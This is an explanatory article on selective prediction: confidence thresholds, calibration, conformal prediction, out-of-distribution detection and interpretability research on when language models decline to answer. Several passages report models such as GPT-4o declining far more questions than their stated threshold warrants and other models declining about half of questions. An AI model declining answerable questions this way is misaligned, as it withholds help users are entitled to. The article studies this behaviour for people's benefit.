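| Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 60% | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 75% | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 90% | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
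| 94% | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |

A stricter cut-off usually lowers the risk, but moving from 75% to 90% raises it, because this discards three right answers and keeps the mistake the program made at 92% confidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tested cut-offs on six language models including GPT-5.2, notes that risk is certain to fall as coverage falls only if the confidence scores rank cases properly.

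The same network can have very different curves depending on how engineers calculate its confidence. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared the highest softmax percentage with a more elaborate method, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much its output varies. When the network answered 60% of cases on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it got about 10% of its answers wrong with softmax and more than 20% wrong with the other method.

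### Selective answering by language models

Language models can use the same procedure once they have a confidence score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models released up to early 2026 and found that some were fairly well calibrated. GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 6.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 83%, with an ECE of 8.6 points. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models. Models with similar accuracy could differ in calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 was right nearly as often as Opus 4.6 but had twice the ECE. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and had an ECE of 34 points.

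The choice of confidence score can greatly affect a model's error rate and how many questions it can answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small open models check their own answers, and compared this with a score based on the average probability of the words in an answer. When one model answered 80% of a set of science questions, self-checking cut its error rate from 37% to 27%. With a 10% error rate allowed, the model could answer 46% of the questions instead of 1%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, self-checking helped less, and another simple probability score did better.

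Developers can also train a model to decline by itself. To compare the two approaches, they have to measure accuracy at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so these figures don't show which model is better at declining.

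Zhang and colleagues then compared a model trained to decline with the same starting model using an external threshold. The trained model made fewer errors when both answered the same share of questions, but mainly because training had improved its answers. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the starting model would have got wrong. The figure for the external threshold was about 85% with the best confidence score, which measures how far several sampled answers agree in meaning. These were small open models answering factual questions, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. The external threshold has the practical advantage that a user can change it without retraining the model.

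*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested whether models can apply Chow's rule themselves when told the penalty for a wrong answer. It gave 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties from 1 to 100. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing, a model facing a penalty of 25 should answer only when it is more than about 96% confident. The models hardly declined more often as the penalty grew, and they soon scored worse than if they had declined every question.

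In other experiments, models have responded more to penalties, but not by the right amount. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), some frontier models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but did not reach the best score. They chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and weighed the costs in separate steps. GPT-4o, told to use a 10% threshold, still declined 47% of the questions, which would make sense only if its chance of being right was below 10% on all of those. The same paper cites an experiment in which models barely reacted to stated penalties, but got better results when researchers applied a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards, which an ordinary line of code can do. In that experiment, at least, the models' stated confidence contained useful information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer.

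How readily a model declines can matter as much as what it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test subjects correctly. Llama gave false descriptions of 30% and declined the rest, while Gemma gave false descriptions of 59% and declined almost none. Models can also decline too often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Scoring rules can reward a balance between answering and declining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so a model scores best by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The same threshold maximizes Watson's expected score.

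### Thresholds with a guarantee

A hospital may find it hard to quantify the harm of an error, and prefer to require that at most 1% of the program's answers be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a way to set a confidence threshold from such a limit. They rank held-out images by confidence, try different thresholds and count the errors above each one. Because a low count may be luck, they calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, and look for a threshold that keeps this upper estimate under the limit.

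One test of the method used a network that got about 6.5% of small photographs wrong when it answered every time. With an error limit of 1%, the network answered 79% of new images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong. Each limit held with a probability of at least 99.9%. The method uses only the order of the confidence scores, so it works even if the scores are all too high. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar procedure to answers from language models.

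Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. Instead of giving one answer or none, the program returns a set of answers that is likely to include the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, called split conformal prediction. For a hospital that wants the right label in the set 90% of the time, it works like this:

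1. Collect held-out X-rays with known diagnoses, say 99 of them.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct label. A high score means that the program did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. In general, with n cases and an allowed error rate α, this is number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85.
4. For each new X-ray, return every label whose own score would be no higher than 0.85, meaning every label with a probability of at least 15%.

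If the program gives a new X-ray 60% for pneumonia, 25% for fluid, 10% for normal and 5% for a collapsed lung, the set contains pneumonia and fluid. If it gives pneumonia 97%, the set contains only pneumonia. The hospital could accept sets with one label and send the rest to a radiologist, much as some robots ask a person when several actions pass the test.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new X-ray is no different in kind from the 99 held-out ones and no scores are tied, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the correct label is in the set.

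The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the same cases is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this is a weaker condition than drawing every case independently from the same source. It also stresses that the guarantee holds even if the program is very bad. A bad program meets the guarantee by producing large sets, and if its scores are random noise, the sets are useless.

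The 90% is an average over all cases. In an example adapted from Angelopoulos and Bates, a hospital whose patients are 90% adults and 10% infants could meet the guarantee even if the sets always included the right diagnosis for adults and never did for infants. The hospital can guarantee 90% for each group by calculating a separate cut-off for adults and infants, if it has enough held-out cases of both. It can't guarantee 90% for every individual patient without further assumptions. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), the only method that could do so for every possible kind of data is to return all the labels every time.

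The average can also hide a high error rate among the single-label sets that the hospital accepts. Suppose 50 of 100 X-rays get a single label and 10 of those labels are wrong, while the other 50 get larger sets that all include the right label. The sets include the right label for 90 of the 100 patients, as promised, but 20% of the diagnoses that the hospital accepts are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method suits this use better because it limits the error rate among the accepted answers.

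All of these methods rely on future cases resembling the ones used to set the threshold or adjust the confidence. Guo and colleagues assume this when they choose a temperature, as do Geifman and El-Yaniv when they choose a cut-off. With conformal prediction, if all 99 held-out images came from adults, a newborn's X-ray is not equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and the only label in the set could be a confident wrong diagnosis. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as test images moved away from the training data. The hospital would need some other way to detect that the newborn's X-ray differs from the held-out images.

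## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

A program trained only on adult X-rays could recognise a newborn's X-ray as unfamiliar in two ways. Its confidence could drop, or a separate detector could compare the image with the training data. But confidence often doesn't drop, and in many networks it can even rise as inputs become less like the training data.

### Why confidence can rise with distance

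Suppose a program's score for pneumonia rises in proportion to how white the lungs look, while its score for a normal chest stays at 0. One image gets a pneumonia score of 2. Softmax, which turns scores into percentages, gives pneumonia e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 88%. An image with lungs five times as white gets a score of 10, and confidence rises above 99.99%.

Perhaps no training image was nearly that white. The second image might be badly overexposed or show a metal plate. The program learned which side of a dividing line indicates pneumonia, but not how far from the line its training examples lay, and softmax gives a more confident answer the farther an image is from the line.

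Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction for a very common type of network. Its building blocks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. While the same units stay active, the whole network acts as one linear formula. It therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of patches, each with its own formula. The proof has four steps:

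1. Take an input and multiply all its values by a larger and larger number, which moves it outwards along a straight line.
2. Each patch is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The input therefore can't leave a patch and come back later. Because the number of patches is finite, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. Inside this last patch, every label's score changes at a constant rate. One label almost always gains on all the others, so its lead grows without limit.
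4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so confidence in that label approaches 100%.

The proof assumes that no two labels' scores change in exactly the same way within a patch, and such a match would be very unusual in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by 2 only means that the input has to move about twice as far to reach the same confidence. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, because these inputs pass it easily.

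Some other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. In these networks, each training example contributes less to the scores the farther it is from the input. When an input is far from all the examples, the scores are nearly equal, so a program with ten labels gives each about 10%. Hein and colleagues left open whether ordinary neural networks could have a similar guarantee.

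The proof doesn't cover transformers, whose attention layers don't divide into linear patches. It also doesn't directly cover images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and can't be scaled up indefinitely. To test how much this limit matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some label. For a network trained to read handwritten digits, the median scaling factor was only 1.5. They then brought the scaled images back into the valid range of brightness. Each of four normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

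### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried training networks to give low confidence on noise. Half of the images in each training step were noise, and they penalised the network for favouring any label on these images. For each noise image, they searched for a slightly altered version that made the network more confident, and applied the penalty to that version too.

The table shows the average confidence of networks that learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

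| Images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other kinds of object | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

The ordinary network was less confident on unfamiliar images, so its confidence gave some warning. But a cut-off low enough to keep 95% of the familiar photographs would also have let through 78% of the house numbers. With noise training, far fewer house numbers would have got through, and the network was no less accurate. The training made almost no difference for photographs of other objects, which look much more like the training images. A newborn's chest also looks much more like an adult's chest than like noise, so the hospital could not count on noise training to catch it.

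Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, used noise only before the real training began. Engineers normally start with a network whose connections have random strengths. Cheon and Paik found that such a network can be highly confident before it has learned anything, and they argue that this contributes to overconfidence later. So they first trained the network on noise images with random labels, drawing new ones at every step. Since nothing in the image predicts the label, the network does best by giving each of the ten labels a probability of about 10%. Then they trained it on photographs as usual.

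After this warm-up, the gap between average confidence and accuracy on new photographs was no longer statistically significant. The networks were also less confident on house numbers and better at separating them from familiar photographs. Cheon and Paik did the research at KAIST, a Korean university, and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026. The university's announcement, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, calls the warm-up a key technology for nearly all deep learning models and links it to metacognition.

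The experiments in the preprint support a narrower claim. The networks had two to six layers and learned from at most 32,000 small photographs. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that the tasks were simple and the networks small, though they expect the result to carry over to larger ones. For unfamiliar images, they used house numbers, which Hein and colleagues' noise training had also handled well. Photographs of other objects would be a harder test. Cheon and Paik's networks also used ReLUs, so Hein's proof still applies and confidence should approach 100% far enough from the data.

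Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, use noise to train an additional model that estimates how uncertain an already trained network is. They report better results than existing methods on a range of benchmarks.

### Detectors and what they miss

Instead of changing the network, engineers can add a detector that scores how unusual each input is. The program may still be able to handle an unusual input, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the same labels still apply, from semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class that wasn't in the training data. An X-ray from a new scanner is an example of covariate shift. The program may read it correctly, so a hospital that rejects every unusual input will lose some good answers.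 A photo of an aeroplane is an example of semantic shift for a program trained only on cats and dogs, because none of its available labels is right.

**Distance to the training data.** Many detectors use a network's features, the numbers it calculates just before its scores. They measure how far a new image's features lie from the centre of the nearest class in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If a feature averages 50 with a spread of 2, a value of 60 is five spreads away and is very unusual, but if the spread is 20, the same value is half a spread away and is ordinary.

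Detecting unfamiliar images from a network's features works only if those features capture whatever makes the new images different. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features. The detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

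Larger networks had the same problem. Li, Lu and colleagues used features from four networks trained on ImageNet photographs to fit a simple classifier to examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with the unfamiliar examples, which a real detector wouldn't have beforehand, the classifier couldn't cleanly separate the more difficult collections from the familiar images.

Even if some features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, the detector may give too much weight to irrelevant features. Li, Lu and colleagues raised the area under the curve by more than 10 points on average by keeping only the most useful features. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to find those features, and the best features for one collection made detection worse on others.

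Engineers can also treat low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. This can fail because softmax only compares the known labels. An image of a foot may get 98%, while an adult X-ray with faint early signs of pneumonia may get 55% although the program has seen hundreds like it. Even so, Li, Lu and colleagues note that the highest softmax percentage is still competitive with much more elaborate methods on current benchmarks.

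A density model learns how likely each possible image is, without any labels. The hospital could train one on its adult X-rays and refuse any image that the model rates as unlikely. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 and measured the average number of bits it needed to encode each value in an image. Fewer bits mean that the model rates the image as more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.464 bits per value, but images of house numbers, which were not in the training data, took only 2.389. An image of this size has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

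A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely than new pictures of clothing. Two other types of density model showed the same pattern. But a model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse mistake of rating CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as most common when the new images are simpler than the training images.

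A biased coin shows how an outcome can be both likely and strange. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that one of them nearly always turns up, and anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin. Similarly, a very plain image may have a higher density under a model than typical images do, yet be very unlikely to turn up in a sample from that model.

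**Disagreement within an ensemble.** An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Wide disagreement about a new input suggests that the training data wasn't enough to determine the answer. If five networks give an X-ray a 95%, 80%, 60%, 35% and 20% chance of showing pneumonia, the hospital should send the X-ray to a radiologist.

Agreement is less informative, because if all five learned from adults, they may rely on the same features and give the newborn 97%, 98%, 96%, 99% and 98%. Li, Lu and colleagues include ensembles among the remedies that don't solve the underlying problem. Running several networks also takes more computing. McGill University (2026) announced a more energy-efficient way to build systems that indicate when a model is working beyond its training conditions.

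Li, Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect a network to detect unfamiliar classes if it has only learned to tell familiar ones apart. Their conclusion is convincing for the cats and dogs, and their ImageNet results suggest that larger networks have the same problem. Detectors can still be useful: a hospital can collect X-rays of infants, feet and badly exposed chests, and train a detector to recognise them. But the detector may still miss a kind of image that nobody thought to collect.

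### Learners that know what they know

Theorists have asked whether a learner could be designed to avoid this by answering only when it can't be wrong. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) call this KWIK learning. The learner receives one input at a time and either predicts the answer or says "I don't know", in which case it is shown the answer. A single inaccurate prediction counts as failure, and the number of "I don't know"s must stay below a fixed limit. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the learner can't rely on future inputs resembling past ones.

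The simplest method starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each input, the learner computes what each remaining hypothesis predicts. If they all agree, it outputs that answer, which must be right because the true hypothesis is among them. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so with n hypotheses the learner outputs it at most n − 1 times.

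Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar with one instigator and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. With three regulars, Ann, Bob and Carol, there are six hypotheses about who plays which role. The table tracks these hypotheses over three nights.

| Instigator | Peacemaker | Night 1: Ann and Bob | Night 2: all three | Night 3: Ann alone |
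|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bob | No fight | | |
| Ann | Carol | Fight | No fight | Fight |
| Bob | Ann | No fight | | |
| Bob | Carol | Fight | No fight | No fight |
| Carol | Ann | No fight | | |
| Carol | Bob | No fight | | |
| *Learner's answer* | | *Don't know* | *No fight* | *Don't know* |
| *What happens* | | *Fight* | *No fight* | *No fight* |

The fight on the first night rules out four hypotheses. On the second night the learner has never seen this group together, but both remaining hypotheses make Carol the peacemaker, so it correctly predicts a quiet evening. After the third night only one hypothesis is left, and the learner can predict every later evening. It has output "I don't know" twice, and could not have done so more than five times.

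Suppose that the truth is not on the list. Ann and Bob fight whenever they meet, and Carol has no effect. The first night goes as before. On the second night the learner predicts no fight, and there is one. It doesn't discover its mistake, because it sees the outcome only after saying "I don't know". On the third night Ann comes in alone and there is no fight, so the learner becomes certain that Bob starts the fights and Carol stops them. It never says "I don't know" again, and it is wrong whenever all three come in or Bob comes in alone.

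In some problems, a learner can discover that its list of hypotheses is incomplete when an answer rules out all of them, but that can't happen here. The learner says "I don't know" only when some of the remaining hypotheses predict a fight and others predict none, so either outcome leaves at least one. A learner that checked the outcome of every night would notice after the second night, but it would already have made the mistake. MYCIN's cholera advice went wrong in a similar way, because its rules didn't include the possibility that the patient would die before the drug worked.

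The guarantee can also require a very large number of "I don't know"s. One family of rules depends on whether every item on an unknown checklist is present. With n possible items, a learner that may guess can learn the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows like 2 to the power n/2. With 40 items, that is about a million "I don't know"s, compared with at most 41 mistakes.

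Learners have to output "I don't know" more often when outcomes are random. To estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% certainty, Li, Littman and Walsh's method outputs "I don't know" 738 times. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) studied learners that output "I don't know" less often in exchange for being allowed a limited number of mistakes.

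### Guarantees for unfamiliar cases

The hospital's program usually learns from one set of labelled cases and isn't shown the right answer when it later refuses a case. It can still apply the same idea and answer only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this approach under the name perfect selective classification.

Suppose a program is learning which resting heart rates are normal, and assumes that they form a single range. Its training patients had normal rates of 60, 72 and 95 beats per minute and abnormal rates of 45 and 110. Every range that fits these cases includes all rates from 60 to 95 and excludes rates of 45 or below and 110 or above. Under that assumption, the program can answer in those regions without risk of error, and it declines to answer between 45 and 60 and between 95 and 110.

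But the training patients were all adults. A heart rate of 140 is healthy for a newborn, yet the program would label it abnormal without indicating any uncertainty. Its reasoning would be valid but based on the false assumption that one range applies to everybody.

Even when the assumption holds, a learner that makes no errors and refuses few inputs can need too much data. Rivest and Sloan asked for such learners in 1988, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues recount in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Two years later, Kivinen showed that this can take an exponential number of examples even for rectangles, which amount to a normal range for each of several measurements.

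Goldwasser and colleagues accept a small error rate instead, and in return allow the new cases to come from anywhere, including from an adversary. Their method needs a batch of new cases, without labels, before it decides which ones to answer:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled cases in the usual way.
2. Look for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on nearly all the training cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
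3. Decline every case on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such second classifier exists.

Any remaining answers can't be wrong very often. If they were, the true rule would agree with the first classifier on the training cases and disagree with it on many of the new ones, so step 2 would have found that rule or a classifier like it.

The batch matters because a case that looks normal by itself can look suspicious in a group. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a program trained on lung scans from before 2019. A single COVID-19 scan might pass as normal, but a dense cluster of similar scans with no counterpart in the training data would stand out. In a small experiment, they trained on handwritten lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. Their method was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it declined to classify were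 capitals.

The guarantee limits the error rate on new cases and the share of cases like the training data that the program declines. It can't set a fixed limit on the share of new cases declined, because the program may have to decline all of them if they differ enough from the training data. For example, suppose the program declines 1% of adults, and 10% of new patients are infants whose X-rays never resemble an adult's. It would then decline at most 11% of new patients, possibly including every infant. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such uneven refusals can be harmful, and that collecting more diverse training data is often better.

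The guarantee also assumes that the correct label for a given input is the same in training and in use. This assumption fails for the heart-rate program, because 140 is abnormal in an adult but normal in a newborn. The chosen type of classifier must also be able to represent the true rule. If the best available rule is wrong in 1% of cases, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below about 10% (the square root of 1%), up to a constant factor.

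Because the method needs a batch, it is also of limited use for a single newborn at night. A hospital could run it every week to find out whether a group of infants had got unreliable readings. That would be useful, but the warning would come late for the first infants in the group.

Other theorists have asked when detection is possible at all. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) studies programs that must sort familiar cases into classes and also recognise cases from unknown classes, without seeing examples of the unknown classes during training. Fang proves that, under several sets of conditions, no learning algorithm can do this reliably. One obstacle is that some unfamiliar cases may look exactly like familiar ones, and no amount of data would let a detector tell them apart. Fang also notes that some of these conditions may not hold in practice, and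 identifies practical settings where detection can be learned.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that part of the pessimism comes from using a strict definition of learning. This definition, uniform learnability, requires one number of training examples to be enough for every problem of a given kind. Non-uniform learnability, a weaker definition, lets the number depend on the problem. Under it, several negative results become positive, and they provide algorithms for the cases where detection is learnable. A hospital with such an algorithm could rely on its detector eventually becoming good enough, but might not know in advance how many X-rays that would take.

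## What language models register about their own knowledge

Comparing new inputs with the training data helps little with a language model, because a question about an obscure basketball player looks almost the same as one about a famous player. The difference is in how much the model retained about each player. Researchers therefore look for a signal that separates facts the model can recall from facts it can't, and test whether it affects what the model does.

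### Ways to measure confidence

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking a token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the model's confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. Confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so neither wording's probability shows its full confidence in the answer. Some companies also hide the probabilities from users.

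Researchers can instead ask the model how sure it is. They can do this with any chatbot, but a model may write "I'm fairly sure" because people often write that after such a question, regardless of what is happening inside the network.

A probe avoids both problems, but it requires access to the network's internal activity. Researchers record this activity on many questions, then fit a simple formula that uses it to predict whether the model's answer will be right. If the formula works, the activity contains information about correctness, but the model may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means altering the activity and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

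Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues did much of the early work in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that large models' answer probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. When models proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, the probability they gave to "true" was a useful guide to accuracy. The researchers also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, whether they would know the answer. This ability carried over partly to new kinds of question, but the estimates were less well calibrated there. The results showed that researchers could get a confidence signal out of a model, but not whether a model uses such a signal when it decides whether to answer.

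### Recognising a name

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, seems to have an internal signal that registers whether it recognises a name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a circuit, or set of connected components, that by default pushes the model to say it can't answer. When a question mentions a person or thing the model recognises, a "known entity" signal suppresses this circuit and the model answers.

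But a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. Suppose someone asks for the title of a famous physicist's first school essay. Recognising the name suppresses the model's default refusal, but the model has never come across the title, so it makes one up. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this kind of error causes many of the false statements that models invent. The keen reader of Australian history makes a similar mistake when she feels she must know who the third prime minister was.

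In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found a related signal in three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many components, to look for components that were active almost only on known items or almost only on unknown ones.

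In the smaller Gemma model, one component was active for the real names Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while a second, "unknown" component was active for the altered versions "Michael Joordan", *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two components made this distinction for all four kinds of item. The "unknown" component was also more active on titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

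To test whether the components affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown items. When they boosted the "unknown" component, the model declined nearly all of them. When they removed its influence, the model declined far fewer than usual. Boosting the "known" component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

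The components also affect recall. The parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name when the "unknown" component is strong.

Asking the model directly was a much less accurate way to find out what it recognised. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given item, it tended to answer "yes" even when the item was unknown. A user who relied on these answers would therefore miss a signal that strongly affects when the model declines to answer.

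Recognition doesn't help with questions that the model agrees to answer and then gets wrong. For these, Ferrando and colleagues searched a small Gemma chat model for a component whose activity just before the reply differed between right and wrong answers. The best one separated them with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 would be guessing. It was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

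### Whether confidence drives the decision to decline

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models rely on confidence when they decline. They used 1,000 questions on obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with one right option and three wrong ones. The main experiments had four phases:

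1. Four models answered every question, with no option to decline. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer and corrected it with temperature scaling. Separately, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which let them decline.
3. The researchers steered one model, Gemma 3 27B, towards higher or lower confidence on 500 questions.
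4. The models had to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

Because nobody could decline in phase 1, its confidence scores can't simply reflect a decision to decline.

In phase 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o was much more likely to decline when its phase 1 confidence had been low. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. The change was gradual, following roughly this curve:

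chance of declining = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((confidence − 77) ÷ 20))

GPT-4o would decline to answer 73% of the time at 57% confidence, and still 27% of the time at 97% confidence. A program with a strict cut-off at 77% would always decline at 57% and always answer at 97%.

The exact threshold deserves little weight. The 77% figure takes difficulty into account as well as confidence, and the coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues list for confidence alone put the threshold at about 56%. Estimates for the other models ranged from 38% for Gemma to 74% for DeepSeek.

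### Why declining helped so little

GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions in phase 2. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, only slightly higher than the 63.7% it scored when it had to answer every question. Out of 1,000 questions, it answered 300 correctly and 134 incorrectly. If its underlying answers stayed the same, declining removed 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones.

By Chow's rule, this is a poor trade. A 77% threshold suits a user who would rather have no answer than one with less than a 77% chance of being right. GPT-4o's answers were right only 69.1% of the time, so that user would have been better off if GPT-4o had declined every question. DeepSeek did somewhat better, declining 82% of the questions and getting 76.7% of the rest right, up from 67.7%.

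One reason is that the models' confidence didn't separate right from wrong answers very well. The table shows the AUROC for both measures of confidence on the main 1,000 questions.

| Model | Answer probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 |

On the separate questions that Kumaran and colleagues used for temperature scaling, answer probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.90. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it is unlikely to explain such a large gap. It is therefore unclear how well the signal would work on other questions.

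For most of the models, stated confidence was barely better than guessing at indicating whether an answer was right. Yet it helped to predict which questions the models would decline, even after the researchers took answer probability into account.

The prompt may also have weakened the results. Every question had a right answer, but the prompt said that some might not, and told the models to choose the fifth option if no answer was clearly correct. A model might have declined because it didn't know the answer, or because it wrongly concluded that all four options were false. The second reason is a judgement about the question, which a model could make with great confidence. The prompt also encouraged caution, so GPT-4o might decline much less often in ordinary use.

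The phase 4 instructions avoided this ambiguity. They told the models to estimate silently how likely they were to be right, and the fifth option now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. GPT-4o again declined more often when its phase 1 confidence was lower, and when the threshold was higher. But raising the threshold by 10 points improved its accuracy by only about 1 point.

GPT-4o was also too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. It was also too cautious in the earlier experiment with a 10% threshold. DeepSeek came much closer, declining half the time at a threshold of about 76%.

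With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 rewordings and chose the one that made Gemma decline most reliably at a threshold of 100%. They also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions in phase 2. So their results describe models that decline when given a suitable prompt. A hospital could not assume that another model, or the same model with a different prompt, would use its confidence in the same way.

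### What steering changed

For phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's internal activity on 25 correct answers with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They subtracted the average low-confidence activity from the average high-confidence activity. Adding this difference to Gemma's activity on new questions raised its confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. With the strongest steering, it declined 66.5% when the researchers lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it. The accuracy of the answers it gave went only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so declining far more often did not make its answers much more reliable.

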